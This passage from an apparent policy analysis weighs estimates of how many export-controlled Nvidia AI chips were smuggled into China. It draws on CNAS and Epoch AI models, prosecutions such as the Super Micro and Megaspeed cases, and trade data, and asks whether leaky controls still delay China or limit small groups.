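As a separate check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stock figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS describes this data as patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

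Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations that should agree, because every smuggled chip must leave a lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China.

The first calculation starts with smuggling cases from indictments and press investigations. These cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the computing power. The researchers reduce the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scale it up to allow for undetected smuggling.

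A simplified version shows how much depends on that last step. The model treats between half and all of the Super Micro servers as having reached China, and between none and all of the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed. Taking the midpoint for each and adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. The model also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists detect a share p of all smuggling, the total is

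S = 153,000 / p.

If p, the share of diverted hardware that is detected, is 80%, the total is 191,000. It rises to 612,000 if p is 25% and to 1.5 million if p is 10%. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the spread comes from p, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25% for p, partly because investigators are thought to detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It gives the range for p as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

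The second calculation starts from the market inside China. It multiplies an estimated 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 by roughly 200 to 12,000 chips sold per dealer a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. In 2024 The New York Times counted nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell controlled chips and spoke to 11 of them, but most of the sales figures come from the dealers themselves.

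The simulation then averages random results from the two calculations, which produces a narrower range than either has alone. The narrower range would be justified if the calculations' errors were unrelated, but several cases appear in both, and the dealer figures come partly from the CNAS model. The newsletter ChinaTalk also based its estimate for 2025 on that model. The three estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if they didn't share inputs.

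### Why the unit matters

Setting 140,000 beside 660,000 suggests that one estimate is almost five times the other. But the first counts chips in one year, and the second counts computing power over a longer period. Epoch AI gives figures in both units, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
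| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For 2024, the two estimates differ by 24% in chips but by 54% in H100-equivalents, because the older one assumes that a larger share of the smuggled chips were A100s, which have about a third of an H100's computing power. For 2025, the newer estimate has more H100-equivalents than chips because it assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells and counts a B200 as roughly 2.5 H100s. The number of chips is more useful to an inspector looking for missing hardware, and the computing power is more useful for estimating what China could train.

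### What investigators have traced

A joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) reports charges against 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling since President Trump returned to office. It values the alleged smuggling at billions of dollars. The number of defendants says little about the number of chips, since one case may involve a few hundred and another tens of thousands. The public record also mixes proven facts with much weaker claims:

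| Case or record | Quantity or value | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | A plea deal indicates that they reached China |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold to Company-1, at least $510 million of them allegedly sent to China within weeks | One guilty plea, other charges unproven |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers | US charges from October 2026, unproven |
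| Network described by The Information | About 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion | Press allegation that Reuters could not verify |
| Chinese university purchases | 56 chips worth $1.7 million | Chinese government records |
| Shipments to Hong Kong and China | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | Analysis of trade data |
| Malaysian airport seizures, 2026 | 102 servers | Intercepted before re-export |

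Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes the charges against Earthmade's owner, who prosecutors say bought servers with false end-user documents and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore. It also describes a much larger network, reported by The Information, that allegedly involved 240,000 chips and included Megaspeed. Adding those chips to the ones missing from Megaspeed could therefore count some of them twice.

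*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS, documents the university purchases and the 50 shipments. Chinese universities and research institutes bought the 56 chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. The shipments passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong company handled $8.7 million of the trade on a single day in March 2025, the month before Washington tightened its rules. Some of the valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and some had suspiciously round prices.

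These sums are far smaller than those in the Super Micro allegations because Kondi counted only chips named explicitly in public documents. If a tender lists only "a server", the total excludes any H100s inside it.

Proven cases set a minimum for how many chips escape the controls. If 1,776 chips reached China, the true total is at least that, and each newly proven case can only raise the minimum. Allegations don't set a minimum, because some may be false. Epoch AI calls its total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents neither a floor nor a ceiling, although it considers it almost certain that the real number is higher. Seized chips don't belong in the total, since they never arrived. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers linked the latest Malaysian seizure to a syndicate behind five attempts,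 but this doesn't show how many other shipments got through.

Trade statistics can help check estimates of smuggling without relying on known cases. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the roughly $31,000 a chip implied by the Super Micro figures, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 chips. But two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, and not every server contains AI chips. The gap is a good reason to investigate Malaysia, but it doesn't prove that 100,000 chips were smuggled through the country.

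### Megaspeed

Megaspeed affects the estimates because it may be the largest single source of leaked GPUs or may have leaked none. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found servers equivalent to only about 86,000. Some of the other 50,000 may have been in boxes or in transit.

According to the Department of Justice statement, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. That June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and American and Singaporean officials visited the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement, dated 17 November 2026, announced no charges against Megaspeed.

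The no-sell listing may not have stopped supplies. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

The strongest physical evidence is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, the rack's Taiwanese manufacturer, traced its serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia, to whom it had legally shipped the rack as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte traced the buyer only after someone had found the rack. Financing documents link the rack to a site associated with a former Megaspeed executive. The evidence shows that the rack went from Malaysia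 to Shanghai, but not who sent it there or whether Megaspeed was involved.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said that Nvidia had followed the export rules, had never knowingly diverted chips and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also described Megaspeed blocking some of Nvidia's inspections. He said that servers often stay boxed for weeks or months before installation, and that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales. Because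 Nvidia could not inspect everything, its failure to find proof is only weak evidence that Megaspeed did not smuggle chips.

Senators also asked Huang about a November 2025 interview, five months after the no-sell listing, in which he said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he replied that Nvidia had not believed at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he had learned of the listing only after it happened. His opening statement also described what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if chips had reached China.

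### Renting abroad and buying from Huawei

A Chinese company can use controlled chips without importing them by renting computing power in another country, training its model there and bringing home only the weights. The weights of even a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 fit on a pocket-sized drive. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to return with finished models. Malaysia looked into reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers there and found no evidence of illicit chip trading, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. That isn't surprising, since American rules generally allowed such rentals until the November 2026 rule required licences for the larger ones.

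The smuggling estimates exclude rented chips, and most reports of renting describe single customers or sites, so they don't provide a total. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* quotes a senator's letter to the Commerce Secretary, which cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips overseas. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* describes a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, which a large Chinese technology company is expected to use.

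The roughly 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed equal nearly two-thirds of the chips that CNAS estimates smugglers moved in 2024. Nvidia's count doesn't show how many of Megaspeed's GPUs served Chinese customers, but a few rental companies of this size could matter as much as all the smuggling rings together.

China also makes its own AI chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei got some of its chips from TSMC, which is subject to the controls, allegedly by buying through front companies. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes others, and Washington can restrict it only indirectly, through the machines and memory its production needs. According to Eastland, the Match Act, one of the bills attached to the annual defence package, would require foreign toolmakers such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China.

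Epoch AI's figures set a rough upper limit on Huawei's output, which it doesn't report separately. It says the alleged diversions of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents are about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made by the end of 2025. That puts lawful supply at roughly 1.2 million, of which about 220,000 came from Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to meet earlier export rules. All Chinese chipmakers together, including Huawei, therefore supplied at most about a million H100-equivalents, and probably less, because China had also legally imported other Nvidia chips.

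Raw computing power may overstate how useful Chinese chips are. Of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China for which CNAS had hardware data, only two were trained on Chinese chips. That count dates from early 2025, so developers may rely more on Chinese chips now.

Legal sales from the United States also remain large. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips sold to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026, though it has stopped selling the H200 there. That is nearly as much as the $2.5 billion of servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

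### Whether a leaky control can still work

Critics say that leaks on this scale show the controls have failed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that fast-growing demand makes the controls hard to enforce, and that it is outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint. Defenders can reply that controls that leak may still be worthwhile if they delay China's AI developers, make their chips more expensive or keep their clusters small.

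Most of the evidence on price supports the defenders of the controls. Smuggled chips sell for about 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed budget buys between half and two-thirds as many. In one listed order, a Chinese customer paid $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. An alleged diversion in the same list works out at about $25,000 a chip at the manufacturer's price. But the Financial Times reported in a September 2024 headline, cited by CNAS, that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. If chips had been badly scarce, rents should have been high.

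Delay is harder to judge. The newest chips seem to have arrived quickly, since the Super Micro indictment alleges that B200s were going to China from April 2025, and in July the Financial Times described them as widely available on the Chinese market. The total amount of computing power may matter more than access to the latest model, though. If China's lawful supply is L, smuggled supply is S and the total would normally double in a time T, smuggling has moved China forward by

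t = T × log₂((L + S)/L).

Assuming a doubling time of one year, with L at 1.2 million H100-equivalents and S at 660,000, smuggling was equivalent to about eight months of growth. The low and high ends of the smuggling estimate give about four and 15 months.

The same approach can estimate how far the controls have set China back, but it requires a guess about how many chips China would have bought without them. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's total, which puts that total at around 22 million. China's 1.86 million, including smuggled chips, are about 8% of it. If China would otherwise have held 20%, or 4.4 million, the controls have delayed it by about 15 months; if 10%, by about three months. Chips rented abroad would shorten both delays. Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying American chips, so the American controls don't account for the whole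 shortage.

Cluster size gives the defenders some support, though the evidence is old. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated early on that the largest known Chinese clusters were a third the size of the largest American ones. It also thought that China could build far bigger clusters within a year by gathering its scattered chips. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is useful for running models but far fewer than the 16,384 that Meta used to train Llama 3. But the alleged bulk diversions would have supplied enough chips for a cluster that large.

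The controls have probably slowed China, though the delay could be a few months or more than a year. The fact that some chips get through doesn't by itself show that the controls have failed, but any claim that they have succeeded must account for how many do.

Researchers could narrow the disagreement most by estimating the share of smuggled chips that investigators detect, and they could do this with serial numbers. Suppose prosecutors have the serial numbers of 100,000 diverted chips, and researchers record the numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips on sale or under repair in China. If 250 of those are on the prosecutors' list, investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggled chips, so the total is around 400,000. With a truly random sample, the 95% range would be roughly 360,000 to 450,000, much narrower than the range of any current estimate. But dealers would not provide a random sample,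 and chips bought by large companies may never reach a shop. Repair businesses might be a better source than adverts, because a seller can advertise chips that don't exist.

Regular data on the price of the same chip inside and outside China would also help. If the gap closed while demand stayed high, the controls would be losing their effect. To test the argument about clusters, researchers would need to know how many chips work together at the largest Chinese sites and how long new chips sit uninstalled. Hardware traces in published model weights could show which chips were used, but not how many.

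### Small purchases and small groups

The quantities in Chinese military and university records are much closer to what a private group might want. Thubron, in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, describes how the research firm WireScreen reviewed about 3,800 Chinese procurement records. In roughly 500 cases between 2019 and 2025, military units sought Nvidia products, often a single server with eight GPUs. A request doesn't prove a purchase, but some purchases certainly took place. The Standard's *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers* reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology obtained a server with eight A100s and Beihang University a workstation with four, although both universities are on a US blacklist.

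Nvidia replied that a few dozen second-hand GPUs would not power advanced military AI. Analysts quoted in the same article said that even a laboratory-sized system can adapt published models for military research or cyber operations. Their point also applies to private groups, because limiting a buyer to a small cluster works only if the buyer needs a large one.

A leak of chips that barely matters in competition between states could still defeat a possession limit. Even if controls stopped all but one in 10,000 of the world's roughly 20 million advanced chips from leaking, about 2,000 would escape. That is negligible for a country trying to catch up with the United States, but enough for some 60 systems of 32 chips each.

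Higher prices would probably hurt a small group more than a state. If smuggling doubled the price of an H100 from $25,000 to $50,000, a system of 32 chips would cost $1.6 million instead of $800,000. A group in the United States can currently avoid that premium by buying its chips legally.

The Chinese market may also be a poor guide to how easily such a group could find a seller under a possession limit. Selling smuggled American chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise and talk to reporters. In a country that restricted possession, dealers would have to hide from the police, and any dealer a buyer found might be an undercover officer.
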